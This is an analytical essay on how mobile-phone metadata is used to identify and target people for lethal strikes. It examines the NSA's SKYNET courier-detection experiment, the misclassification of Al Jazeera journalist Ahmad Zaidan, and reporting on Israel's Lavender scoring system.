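# Phone metadata and mistaken identity in lethal targeting

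## From a phone to a person: the inferences behind a strike

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use mobile phone records to decide who belongs to an armed group and to find the people they have decided to kill. Most of these records are metadata, which show who called whom, when, from where and for how long, but not what was said. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used metadata in SKYNET, a programme that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers. Metadata is also reportedly one of the inputs to Lavender, an Israeli military system for listing suspected militants in Gaza. Because a phone record describes only a phone, identifying the person using it and deciding that the person is a lawful target takes several inferences, any of which can be wrong.

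The best-known official acknowledgement of the practice came from Michael Hayden, a retired general who had headed the NSA and later the CIA. On 1 April 2014, Hayden debated privacy and the NSA with David Cole, a Georgetown law professor, at Johns Hopkins University (Jeffery, 2014, *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security*). Cole quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, who had said that metadata "absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life". According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, Hayden was answering that statement when he called it "absolutely correct" and said, "We kill people based on metadata." He then added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata" (ABC News, 2014, *Ex-NSA Chief*). By "this metadata" he apparently meant the phone records of Americans that the NSA was collecting domestically.

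Some later writers drop the qualification. Grothoff and Porup, for example, quote only the first sentence at the start of *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. The omission changes little for strikes abroad, since Hayden was excluding only the domestic records. More importantly, even the full remark does not explain how much evidence besides metadata, if any, an agency wants before it kills someone.

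### What a phone network records

A mobile network divides its territory into cells, each served by radio equipment at a tower. To bill its customers, the operator keeps a call detail record for each call or text message. The 2014 guidelines on examining mobile phones from NIST, the US standards institute, list the fields in such a record. For an outgoing call under GSM, a network standard used worldwide, the record must contain the identity of the caller's SIM card, the number dialled, the cell in which the call began and the duration. It includes the handset's identity only if that is available, the caller's own phone number is optional, and no field records who was speaking.

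Four identifiers matter here, and they are easy to confuse. The IMSI (international mobile subscriber identity) is stored on the SIM card and identifies the subscription. 3GPP, the body that sets the technical standards, gives it at most 15 digits, consisting of a country code, a network code and a subscriber number. The MSISDN is the phone number other people dial. The IMEI (international mobile equipment identity) identifies the handset and stays the same when the user changes the SIM. The cell identity belongs to the network's equipment and gives only a rough location for a phone. NIST warns that a tower can serve phones up to 35 kilometres away and that the edges of a cell shift with terrain, season and the number of calls.

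The first three usually stay together, but they can be separated. A SIM card carries the subscriber's identity into a new handset. The standard reproduced in iTecSpec's *Numbering plan for mobile stations* also provides for changing the IMSI without changing the phone number, and the reverse. In an invented example, a man called Adam starts out with a handset, H1. In March he puts a new SIM card in it. In May he sells the handset to Basil, gives the old SIM card to Clara, and buys another handset. In June Adam loses the newer SIM card, and the operator issues a replacement with the same phone number.

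| Month | Who is using it | Handset (IMEI) | SIM card (IMSI) | Phone number (MSISDN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Adam | H1 | S1 | N1 |
| March | Adam | H1 | S2 | N2 |
| May | Basil | H1 | S3 | N3 |
| May | Clara | H2 | S1 | N1 |
| May | Adam | H3 | S2 | N2 |
| June | Adam | H3 | S4 | N2 |

An analyst who follows the handset H1 watches Adam until the sale and Basil afterwards. An analyst who follows the SIM card S1 sees Adam until March, then no activity, then Clara. The SIM card S2 leads to Adam until June and then becomes inactive, although the number N2 and the handset H3 still lead to him. Each trace is accurate about the object it follows. The cell identity does not help distinguish the three people, because it shows only which part of the network handled a call.

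Intelligence agencies call an identifier used this way a selector. A tasked selector is one that an agency has already chosen to monitor. The NSA slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) use both terms and list travellers by MSISDN and IMSI. Tasking a phone does not establish that its user is a militant.

Names come from the operator's file on its subscribers. According to NIST, such a file usually lists the customer, the person who receives the bill and the user separately where these differ, so even a well-kept file may hold three names for one phone. A prepaid phone bought over the counter may have no name on file at all. In that case, NIST suggests, investigators can work out the owner by matching the pattern and content of the calls against a suspect's known associates. This is sensible detective work, but it means that the name attached to a phone can itself be an inference from metadata,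 and as uncertain as other such inferences.

### Four inferences and their product

A strike that relies on a phone reaches its intended and lawful target only if four statements are all true:

1. This person uses this phone.
2. This person is a militant whom the attacker may lawfully target.
3. The phone is at this place.
4. The person is with the phone now.

The records above concern the link between a person and a phone. Whether that person is a lawful target is partly a question of law. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the conduct of war, allows attacks only on military objectives. It protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) gives the International Committee of the Red Cross's position that, in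 wars against armed groups, members of a group lose civilian protection for as long as their continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting, and that doubt again counts in the person's favour.

That reading does not bind states. Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* recounts that the US Defense Department's law of war manual had rejected any legal duty to apply the presumption since its first edition in 2015. The department reversed itself in July 2023, and the manual now describes a legal duty to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. A shopkeeper who feeds fighters, or a cousin who calls one every evening, does not become a target by that fact alone, but in phone records their contacts and movements may look much like a fighter's.

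Finding the phone is the most technical of the four steps, and probably the one that agencies do best. In *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location*, Schneier pieced together the methods from leaked documents and press reports. An operator can compare a phone's signals at several towers to locate it more precisely than one cell allows. A drone can also carry a device that imitates a tower and makes the phone connect to it. As the drone circles, the device repeatedly measures the signal strength, and software converts the measurements into distances. Schneier quotes a description of one such system, which searches for whichever SIM or phone "the military believes is used by the target". The search therefore relies on a prior belief about who uses the phone, and more accurate geolocation does not make that belief any more certain.

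Other states look for people in the same way. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported a campaign to track the phones of US military personnel and contractors in the Middle East before and during the Iran war. Iran International's *US personnel faced phone-tracking campaign during Iran war* (2026) says that regional networks had blocked repeated "pings", requests through the signalling system between phone networks that can reveal roughly where a roaming phone is. Gulf officials suspected that Iran or its allies were exploiting roaming agreements with local operators, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked hackers used mobile location data to track US personnel* (2026). A US official said there was no evidence that the tracking had played a significant role in attacks, so the reports document efforts to locate people by phone but not killings that resulted from them.

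The last statement, that the person is with the phone, must be true at the moment of the strike. People leave phones at home, lend them to relatives and send them with a driver. Some do this to deceive, and NIST warns that professional criminals may have someone else use their phone to create a false alibi.

If an agency is 90 per cent sure of each of the four statements, and the statements are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. At least one is false in roughly one case out of three. To be 95 per cent sure that all four are true, the agency would need to be almost 99 per cent sure of each.

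Assuming that the links are independent is convenient but not very realistic. In general, the chance that every statement is true is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first is true, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. If each link taken separately has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold can be anywhere from 60 per cent, if no two links ever fail in the same case, to 90 per cent, if they always fail together. Some failures clearly do go together. When Adam sells the handset, he is no longer its user and no longer near it, so one sale breaks two links. This kind of overlap raises the chance that all the links hold above the 66 per cent calculated for independent links.

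That offers little reassurance, because dependence can also make the 90 per cent figures themselves unreliable. Analysts might tie a prepaid phone to a known militant because it often rings the militant's relatives, then count the same calls as evidence that the phone's user is a militant. They would appear to have two links at 90 per cent, but both would rest on the same evidence. If the phone belongs to a harmless cousin, both figures are far too high.

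### Two ways to be wrong about a person

A classification error occurs when analysts tie a phone to the right person but wrongly judge that person to be a militant. An invented example: a wool trader rings a local commander every week to settle road tolls, and analysts list the trader as the commander's courier. An attribution error occurs when they tie a phone, and what it records, to the wrong person. For instance, a fighter sells a SIM card at a market, and the student who buys it inherits the fighter's file. (Getting the phone's position wrong is a different failure again. It can kill people whom nobody had suspected of anything.)

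The distinction matters because correcting one error may not correct the other. A better understanding of how traders behave could clear the wool trader, but not the student. The calls on file really were a fighter's, so reading them more accurately would only make the analysts surer of their mistake. Proof of who holds the SIM card would save the student, but in the trader's case it would only confirm what the analysts already had right.

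### Named targets and unknown ones

How much each error matters depends on whether the attackers know who their target is. In a strike on a named person, sometimes called a "personality strike", they start with a person and look for that person's phone. *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* defines a signature strike as one in which the attackers do not know beforehand who the people are, and act because behaviour observed over several days fits a certain pattern.

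The Obama administration never publicly said what the patterns were. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected what officials, most of them anonymous, had told reporters. For Pakistan, the examples included convoys that looked like those of fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders, travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, and armed men driving towards the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave a much looser definition: "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". The rules for Yemen were reportedly stricter, and officials often cited a plot against Americans. Officials also maintained the intelligence was thorough and drew on days of drone surveillance as well as other sources.

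Most of these signs are things that a camera can see. Phone records can also supply a behavioural signature, made of calls, movements or contacts, but the public examples do not show how often one decided a signature strike. It is also uncertain how common signature strikes were. According to a law article whose abstract appears in Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes*, they made up the vast majority of US drone attacks. The article bases this partly on a 2010 Reuters report that only 8 per cent of some 500 "militants" killed since 2008 were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers. That is indirect evidence at best, because an agency can know the name of a low-ranking fighter.

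To link an unnamed target to a phone, analysts need only show that the person in view produced the pattern. Nearly everything then depends on what the pattern means, so classification error is the main danger. With a named target, the link between person and phone is often the greater uncertainty. Years of reporting may have established that the individual is a senior commander, but not whether this phone is the commander's or who has it today. The two types can overlap, as when an agency follows an unknown user's phone for months and attaches a name only at the end.

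In either type of strike, analysts make the case for attacking a person in a file called a target nomination. An approver, the officer or official who authorises the strike, accepts or rejects it. Who holds that power has changed with US policy. During Donald Trump's first term, military commanders and the CIA could reportedly decide for themselves when to strike suspected terrorists, according to *The enduring problem of grey drone violence*. On 20 January 2021, Joe Biden's first day in office, his national security adviser ordered that strikes outside war zones would need White House permission.

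## How SKYNET inferred couriers from calls and travel

SKYNET produced lists of phones for analysts to examine, well before anyone wrote a target nomination. Its main purpose was to find al-Qaeda's couriers, who carried messages for leaders wary of using phones. Couriers are valuable to an intelligence agency because they lead to other people. The CIA used calling patterns to track the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden's hiding place, as The Intercept (2015) noted.

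Public knowledge of SKYNET comes almost entirely from two sets of NSA slides that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked and The Intercept published in May 2015. The first set describes how analysts searched phone records for suspicious travel. It presents SKYNET as a research effort by five NSA organisations, with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners, and its examples use records from November 2011. The second set, dated 5 June 2012, reports an experiment in which NSA researchers tried to recognise a courier's phone by its behaviour. The slides were made for talks and neither set includes the speaker's explanations, so some of the details below are inferences.

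### From call records to a list of travellers

SKYNET used call detail records in bulk, everyone's and not only those of suspects. According to the first set of slides in The Intercept, the NSA was acquiring them from Pakistan's major phone companies. The slides don't show whether the companies cooperated. The agency converted the records to a common format and sent them to several large computing clusters, where software reduced them to summaries of each phone's movements.

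Each record identifies a cell, so sorting one phone's records by time gives a rough itinerary. The software wrote each itinerary as a "travel phrase", a string of place names that could include a day of the week. One table lists phones that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore from 1 to 4 November 2011. One phrase in the table runs from Torkham, on the Afghan border, through Peshawar to Lahore, with Friday marked.

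To search these phrases, analysts needed some idea of how couriers travel. Part of this idea seems to have come from militants, since one slide sketches a courier's route "as described by the targets", between Waziristan and "probably" Faisalabad. From there, the analysts asked who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom those travellers phoned on arrival, and who travelled to or from Peshawar every other Sunday and somewhere else every week. These are large cities, and many people who fit such a description will be visiting relatives or buying stock for a shop.

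The analysts therefore looked for other signs among the travellers, and the table below lists the main ones. The behaviours come from the slides, but the explanations are only illustrations.

| Behaviour | Why a courier might do it | Why someone else might |
|---|---|---|
| Low use, or incoming calls only | To leave few traces | No credit on a prepaid phone |
| "Excessive" swapping of SIM cards or handsets | To break the trail | Cheaper calls on another network, or a borrowed handset |
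| Frequently switching the phone off | To avoid location tracking | A weak battery or an unreliable power supply |
| Contact with a suspect, directly or through one other person | To receive instructions | Family, trade or journalism |
| Travelling with another phone | To have an escort | A spouse, or a seat on the same bus |

Swapping is the most problematic of these signs. Adam, in the earlier example, swapped three times in four months though he wasn't hiding from anybody. The slides give no threshold for excessive swapping. After a swap, a phone's history may also begin to describe somebody else, so swapping can make a record look more suspicious while making it less reliable as a record of one person.

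Analysts measure contact in hops. Someone who calls a suspect is one hop away, and someone who calls that caller is two hops away. If every phone had 100 contacts, one suspect could be linked to 100 phones at one hop and up to 10,000 more at two. The starting points were also loosely defined. The rule covers "other suspects" and "known tasked selectors", and neither group consists only of confirmed militants.

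The analysts also searched for "meetings", in which another phone was in the same cell at the same time as the possible courier at the end of a journey, and for "sidekicks", phones that made the whole journey together. Two phones in one cell may belong to people who have never met, especially in a crowded city. Repetition makes coincidence less likely, and the analysts checked whether the same phones met consistently. One report gives the number of locations at which phones coincided, in some cases about a dozen. That is good evidence that two phones are connected but much weaker evidence of what the connection is, because colleagues and married couples also keep turning up in the same places.

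The slides put a "human in the loop" at the end of the process to evaluate the travel reports and set priorities. Parsons's *NSA Summaries* likewise describes analysts as responsible for examining the reports and deciding which patterns to follow, though analysts who can consult only more phone records have a limited ability to check the results. Under the instructions, the analyst then repeats the procedure with the phones it has found. This is how investigators uncover a network, but it also means that one mistaken suspect can lead to others. If analysts wrongly list a shopkeeper, for example, the shopkeeper's customers are now one hop from a suspect.

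### The June 2012 experiment

The first set of slides lists "courier machine learning models" among its tools for analysing behaviour. The second set shows how NSA researchers built and tested such models. They gave a computer the records of known couriers' phones and had it calculate which other phones were most similar, instead of writing rules about swapping or switching off.

According to the slides in The Intercept, the researchers received only seven pairs of identifiers, each a phone number and a SIM identity, for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leadership. They wanted to search about 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* takes this to mean 55 million people, but one person may have several selectors, and a family may share one.

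For each selector, the researchers calculated 80 features, numbers that summarise its pattern of life, social contacts and travel. One was the number of different cells a phone had used, and the known couriers moved about more than typical Pakistani users. Another was the average number of incoming voice calls per day. The researchers looked for "different people using phones in similar ways" rather than tracing chains of calls from known suspects. This would let them find a courier who had never phoned anyone on the NSA's lists, but it also meant a phone could score highly without any known link to al-Qaeda.

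As a first check, the researchers used software to arrange a sample of phones into a tree, with similar phones on neighbouring branches. The phones connected with al-Qaeda's leadership "mostly" stayed together, with ordinary phones scattered among them, so the features carried some information about which phones were connected with the leadership.

The researchers tested the model with cross-validation, a standard way to find out whether a model works on cases it has not seen. They built the model from six of the seven pairs, checked how highly it scored the seventh, and repeated this until each pair had been left out once. For comparison, they drew 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. Nobody checked these selectors individually, but couriers are so rare that the assumption can hardly have distorted the result.

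The analysts tried two methods. The simpler one compares each phone with a centroid, which is the average of the six couriers' features. Suppose there are only two features, and the couriers average 40 cells a week and two incoming calls a day. A phone with 38 cells and three calls is close to the centroid and gets a high score, while a phone with five cells and 12 calls is far from it and gets a low score. The real calculation does the same with up to 80 features. The weakness of this method is that the average may not resemble any courier. If some couriers travel constantly and rarely call, while others stay put and call often, the centroid falls between the two groups, where many ordinary people are.

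A random forest can handle such a mixture because it combines many decision trees, which can pick out different kinds of courier. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a classification. The first question might be whether a phone used more than 30 cells, and the next whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The trees differ because each is built from a random sample of the phones and considers a random selection of features at each question. The phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's, so no single tree has to be very accurate.

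Either method produces only scores, and someone must choose a threshold above which a phone counts as suspicious. A low threshold catches more couriers and more innocent people. The researchers compared the methods at the threshold where each one missed half of the couriers, and measured the false alarm rate there, that is, the share of the innocent phones that the model wrongly flagged. The results were as follows:

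| Examples used | Method and features | False alarm rate when half are missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Already tasked, among the 500 highest scores | Already tasked, among the 100 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 (expected) | 0.13 (expected) |
| Known couriers | Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Known couriers | Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | Not given | Not given |
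| Known couriers | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and selectors from reports | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

"Outgoing features" presumably describe only the calls and messages that a phone's user sent. With these features, the centroid did little better than chance. At the threshold that caught half of the couriers, the random forest flagged about 180 of the 100,000 innocent phones, whereas the better centroid flagged 20,000.

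For the last row, the researchers found more examples by searching Anchory, apparently a database of intelligence reports, for reports from one NSA office that contained the word "courier". From those reports, they kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008 per cent, or about eight phones out of 100,000.

This figure is impressive, but the method behind it is rather doubtful. A phone number in a report about a courier might belong to the courier, the courier's brother, or someone an analyst had considered and ruled out. The slides mention no check on this. They also show that the researchers kept a number only if its travel looked interesting, so the examples meant to teach the model how couriers travel already reflected the researchers' own ideas about it. And if any of the seven test couriers appeared in the reports,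 which seems quite possible, a courier set aside for testing could have re-entered the training data through them.

The other measure in the table, mean reciprocal rank, is less flattering. It is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking. A courier in first place contributes 1, one in tenth place 0.1, and one in thousandth place almost nothing. If about 180 innocent phones outscored the middle courier, that courier ranked roughly 180th, far below the tenth place that a mean of 1/9.9 might suggest, and a few others near the top must have pulled the average up. None of the seven can have come first, since a single first place would have raised the mean to at least 1/7.

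Adding the selectors from reports worsened the mean reciprocal rank from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The middle courier rose to around ninth place, while at least one of the best-placed couriers fell. With so few couriers, a change in one courier's position is enough to move the result, so neither number is very reliable. The researchers' concluding slide gives a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent and a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, but these figures come from two different models, and no model in the table achieved both.

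The seven examples may also represent fewer than seven people, because the slides count pairs of identifiers and a courier who changed SIM cards could account for two of them. If one of those pairs was set aside for testing, the other would remain among the training examples, and the model would be tested on a person already in its training data. Whether this happened is unknown, but the NSA itself regarded frequent swapping as typical of the people it was looking for. Even if the pairs did belong to seven people, all seven worked for the same leadership, so the test can measure how well six of them help to find the seventh, but not how well they would help to find a courier for another group with different habits.

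The slides also describe the researchers' first trials, in which the centroid had an equal error rate of 10 to 20 per cent. This is the rate at the threshold where the shares of false alarms and misses are the same. Performance became "much worse" when the researchers restricted the comparison to phones seen in Pakistan that had not left the region and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence allies, because the couriers were harder to distinguish from people whose lives were more like theirs. A false alarm rate therefore depends on the comparison group, and a random sample of Pakistani phone users consists mostly of people who do not move like couriers.

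### Phones the NSA was already watching

The researchers then ran their models on all 55 million selectors. Here they had no list of right answers, so they counted how many of the highest-scoring phones the NSA had already tasked. The best model placed 21 tasked selectors in its top 500 and six in its top 100. In a random order, they would have expected 0.64 and 0.13. Six is about 46 times 0.13, and the slides give this ratio as the improvement over chance. (Parsons writes that the experiment led to the tasking of the 21, but the comparison with chance makes sense only if the NSA had tasked them beforehand.)

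The researchers took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". Chance does not plausibly explain a result so far above the expected number. The model was finding phones that interested the NSA, but those phones did not necessarily belong to couriers.

The baseline shows that tasked selectors were a much broader group than couriers. An expected 0.64 tasked selectors among 500 means that the NSA had tasked about one phone in 780. If that proportion applies to all 55 million selectors, the NSA had tasked about 70,000, far more than the number of couriers anyone supposes al-Qaeda's leaders had. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list of high scorers includes supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". An intelligence officer who travels to meet militants might well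 look like a courier in phone records, and the NSA might have good reasons to monitor the officer. But counting that phone as a success tells us little about whether the model can recognise couriers.

The count is also somewhat circular, because analysts may have tasked some of these phones for the same travel and calling habits that the model measures. In that case, the model would reproduce the analysts' earlier choices, including their mistakes. It is also unclear whether the researchers removed the training examples before counting. If they did not, some tasked phones would rank highly because the model was trained on them, which could explain part of the rise from 5 to 21 after the researchers added selectors from reports.

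The other 479 phones in the top 500 were untasked. The next slide reports that the researchers had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". They took tasked phones near the top as evidence that the model worked, but did not count untasked ones as evidence against it. To learn whether the model had wrongly flagged the untasked phones, someone would have had to investigate a sample of them and find out who was using them. The slides contain no such investigation. The researchers did call their findings preliminary, and wrote only that the number of tasked selectors was "hopefully" a sign of good performance outside the laboratory.

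### Ahmad Zaidan

Among the phones that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the slides attribute the one with the highest score to "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN". Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, a Syrian, was the Islamabad bureau chief of Al Jazeera, the Qatari television network. The slide about him shows his photograph and his number on a US terrorism watch list, and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. It also correctly records that he "works for Al Jazeera". The slides do not give his rank among all 55 million selectors, so calling him the programme's top suspect overstates the evidence.

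"PROB" appears to mean "probably". If so, the NSA qualified its identification of the phone's owner on the slide but not its claim that he was a member of the two organisations. As far as anyone can tell, it qualified the wrong claim. In his published replies, Zaidan objects to the label and the surveillance but does not dispute that the phone was his. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. On this account, the NSA identified the right man but misclassified him.

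His work is enough to explain the pattern. Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times, attended the wedding of bin Laden's son, and received tapes of bin Laden's speeches for broadcast. He told The Intercept that contact with militants was part of his job (*Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, 2015). He published the interviews openly and said, "I am living in Islamabad, you can come ask for me anytime." The press freedom group CPJ (2015) objected that the NSA was treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism in Pakistan, where journalists routinely interview the Taliban.

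Letters that US forces took from bin Laden's house give Zaidan some support. In them, bin Laden discussed a documentary that "brother Ahmad Zaydan" was planning. The Intercept quotes him telling his deputies to obtain the journalist's questions, to make suggestions only indirectly, and not to let him interview the family. He also worried that someone might be tracking Zaidan without Zaidan's knowledge. Bin Laden seems to be managing a reporter he finds useful, which would be an odd way to treat a member of his own organisation. The letters are not proof, and the US government may have had other information. But the slide contains no evidence for the label, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it.

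The label probably did not originate with SKYNET, because Zaidan already had a watch-list number, which suggests that the government had opened a file on him earlier. The researchers then presented his high score as an example of what their program could do. If the file was wrong, they were using one error to confirm another. Neither the file nor the score was independent of his reporting, since both could have come from the same meetings.

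More training data of the same kind might not have helped Zaidan. The model compared couriers with random phone users, and a random sample of 100,000 would contain very few reporters who cover al-Qaeda. To distinguish such a reporter from a courier, the model would need examples of both and features on which they differ. Metadata may not contain such features. The content of Zaidan's calls or his broadcasts might have shown whether he was a courier or a reporter.

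Zaidan later sued the US government. *Algorithmic Reason* (Aradau and Blanke, 2022) discusses the case as an instance of anomaly detection, the search for people who deviate from the usual pattern. That description fits SKYNET's rules about swapping and switching off, but it fits the courier experiment less well, because the researchers there were looking for resemblance, and Zaidan scored highly because his phone behaved like a few others. A person flagged as unusual might be cleared by showing that the behaviour is common, but Zaidan could have shown that every foreign correspondent in Pakistan travelled as he did and still have looked like a courier.

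The label itself frightened him. "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," he told The Intercept, adding that someone else might now kill him and let the Americans take the blame.

### The argument over the slides

The slides attracted much wider attention in February 2016, when Grothoff and Porup suggested in Ars Technica that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. They argued that even a tiny false alarm rate produces many false alarms among 55 million phones. They also cited Patrick Ball, a data scientist and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Nextgov quotes Ball as saying that there were very few known terrorists to train and test a model on, and that the NSA's assessment was "completely bullshit" if the agency had used the same records for both.

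Some retellings dropped this important "if". Nextgov reported that SKYNET did not appear to have been tested on new data. That is wrong about the couriers, at least according to the design described in the slides, in which the researchers held each pair out before trying to find it. It may still be true of the innocent phones. The slides list 100,000 random selectors in both the training description and the test results, but don't make clear whether these were the same phones. If they were, the model had been trained with each of them labelled innocent, and the false alarm rates of 0.18 and 0.008 per cent are too low, possibly by a lot.

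Ball's more measured criticism is more convincing. He told SC Magazine that random forests were a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. Holding couriers out of training to test the model does not fix these problems, because seven pairs from one organisation are a small and unusual sample however they are divided. The only check on the full population was the count of tasked selectors.

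Martin Robbins replied to the Ars Technica article in the Guardian two days after it appeared. His main objection was that no document shows SKYNET scores leading directly to strikes. *Bureaucratic Agency* (Gerwitz, 2016), a blog post that welcomed the reply, summarises Robbins as saying that the programme took a fairly normal approach to sifting through data. On this view, SKYNET was an experiment that sought couriers as leads to follow rather than as people to kill.

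Judging by the documents, Robbins is right. Neither set of slides mentions a strike or supports the claim that the algorithm itself killed thousands, and the first set puts an analyst between the computer's output and any further step. The purpose of the search also supports his view, because an agency that wants a courier to lead it to someone more senior has a reason to keep the courier alive. Jim Treinen, a security researcher at ProtectWise, also thought the algorithm more likely had an advisory role. He told SC Magazine that he would expect human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

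The scores may still have contributed to harm. Research slides from 2012 are poor evidence of how an agency later used a program, and a lead may end in a nomination after several other people have added to the file. A high score may also change how an analyst reads the next piece of evidence. Hayden's remark about killing people based on metadata shows that phone records contributed to strikes, but it does not show that SKYNET's scores did. The Intercept sent the NSA detailed questions about the program and about what the agency did with information on the people it identified, but the NSA declined to answer.

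## What is reported about Lavender

Israeli intelligence officers have described Lavender scores that led directly to bombings, but the public evidence includes no code, data or test results. The SKYNET slides, by contrast, document a scoring method but contain no mention of a strike. The officers' account appeared in April 2024 in *Lavender*, an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. Abraham drew on six unnamed officers who had all served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to produce targets. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian.

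Two other sources, a book and a lecture, predate the war. In 2021 "Brigadier General Y.S." published *The Human-Machine Team*, which includes a short guide to building a "target machine". Five people in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, told Abraham that the author was their commander, whom Human Rights Watch (2024) names as Yossi Sariel. In February 2023 the head of the unit's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. Ynetnews reported at the time that Unit 8200 had used AI to detect Hamas's rocket units during the war of May 2021. Abraham later obtained footage of the lecture and its slides.

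The main claims about Lavender therefore rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military has a tool called Lavender that cross-references intelligence about people in Gaza | The military's own statements |
| Unit 8200 has had a program that ranks people by their likeness to known militants since 2021 | The lecture by one of its officers |
| Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza and marked up to 37,000 people | Anonymous officers |
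| A check of several hundred marked people found 90 per cent accuracy | Anonymous officers |
| Changing phones or addresses raises a person's score | The 2021 book, which does not mention Lavender |
| Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning | An inference by Human Rights Watch from the lecture |

### Scores and a moving threshold

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army used the term "human target" only for senior militants, whom it could bomb at home even with civilians nearby. Before each strike, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the person's rank, find their address and establish when they were home. After 7 October, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. Officers could do these checks by hand for a few dozen commanders but not for tens of thousands of fighters. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said Israel had not routinely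 tracked junior fighters and didn't know who they were.

The officers said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Nobody has explained publicly how the ratings relate to probabilities. A rating of 80 might mean that a person has an 80 per cent chance of being a militant, or only that they rank above most others.

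Four of the officers said Lavender had marked around 37,000 people as potential targets, about 1.6 per cent of the population, and B. described this as the peak. The number "changed all the time", because it depended on where the army set the threshold. B. said that on days when officers ran short of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", under pressure from superiors who shouted for more.

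The 37,000 figure is the number of people the program marked, not an estimate of Hamas's size. It is often mistaken for a number of strikes or deaths. According to IDF (2024), the Israeli military's statement on its data tools, Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, so a list of that length is not implausible. But the army could have made the list almost any length by moving the threshold, so its length does not show how many militants were on it.

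### Features from a book

The best-known details about Lavender are the signs that supposedly made a person suspect: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. All three come from Sariel's book, which gives them as examples of the "hundreds and thousands" of features that such a machine could use. Abraham says the book describes a similar machine without naming Lavender, and Human Rights Watch says only that the book "may provide some insight".

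It probably does, since the author commanded the unit whose AI chief gave the lecture. The examples also resemble the NSA's interest in SIM swaps and contact with suspects. But the book says people choose only the initial features and the machine later finds others, so even a complete list from 2021 might not describe the program officers used in late 2023.

The book also recommends mixing many kinds of data, including photographs, social media connections and "battlefield information" as well as phone records. If Lavender followed this advice, metadata was one of several inputs, and its weight is unknown. The army certainly had phone data in bulk. In October 2023 officers showed journalists a live map of Gaza, divided into 620 sections, which they used to monitor the evacuation of the north. According to Human Rights Watch, the army reportedly tracked over one million phones, roughly the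 number of active mobile subscriptions in Gaza before the war. This evidence doesn't show how much of the data, if any, the army fed into Lavender.

### Learning from known militants alone

A program that sorts people into two groups usually learns from examples of both. An intelligence agency has a list of people it believes to be militants, but it rarely has a list of people it has confirmed to be civilians. Everyone else is unlabelled, and this remainder contains mostly civilians along with the militants the agency hasn't found. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for this situation. (Human Rights Watch glosses the unlabelled data as "negative", but the point of the method is to avoid assuming that.)

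Suppose an invented town has 1,000 adults, of whom 100 are militants, and the army knows 20 of the 100. The program looks at one feature, whether a person changes phones often. In this town 60 of the militants do so, and so do 90 of the 900 civilians. The army cannot see those totals. It sees only this:

| | Known militants | Everyone else | Known militants as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
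| Changes phones often | 12 | 138 | 8% |
| Does not | 8 | 842 | 0.9% |

First, the program learns to tell the known militants from everyone else, and changing phones turns out to be a useful sign. The 8 per cent is the chance that a phone-changer is a militant *whom the army already knows*, not the chance that a phone-changer is a militant. If the army knows one militant in five, there should be five times as many militants in each row as it has found. The program multiplies by five, which gives 40 per cent for those who change phones and just under 5 per cent for those who don't. Both answers are correct; for example, 60 of the 150 phone-changers are militants.

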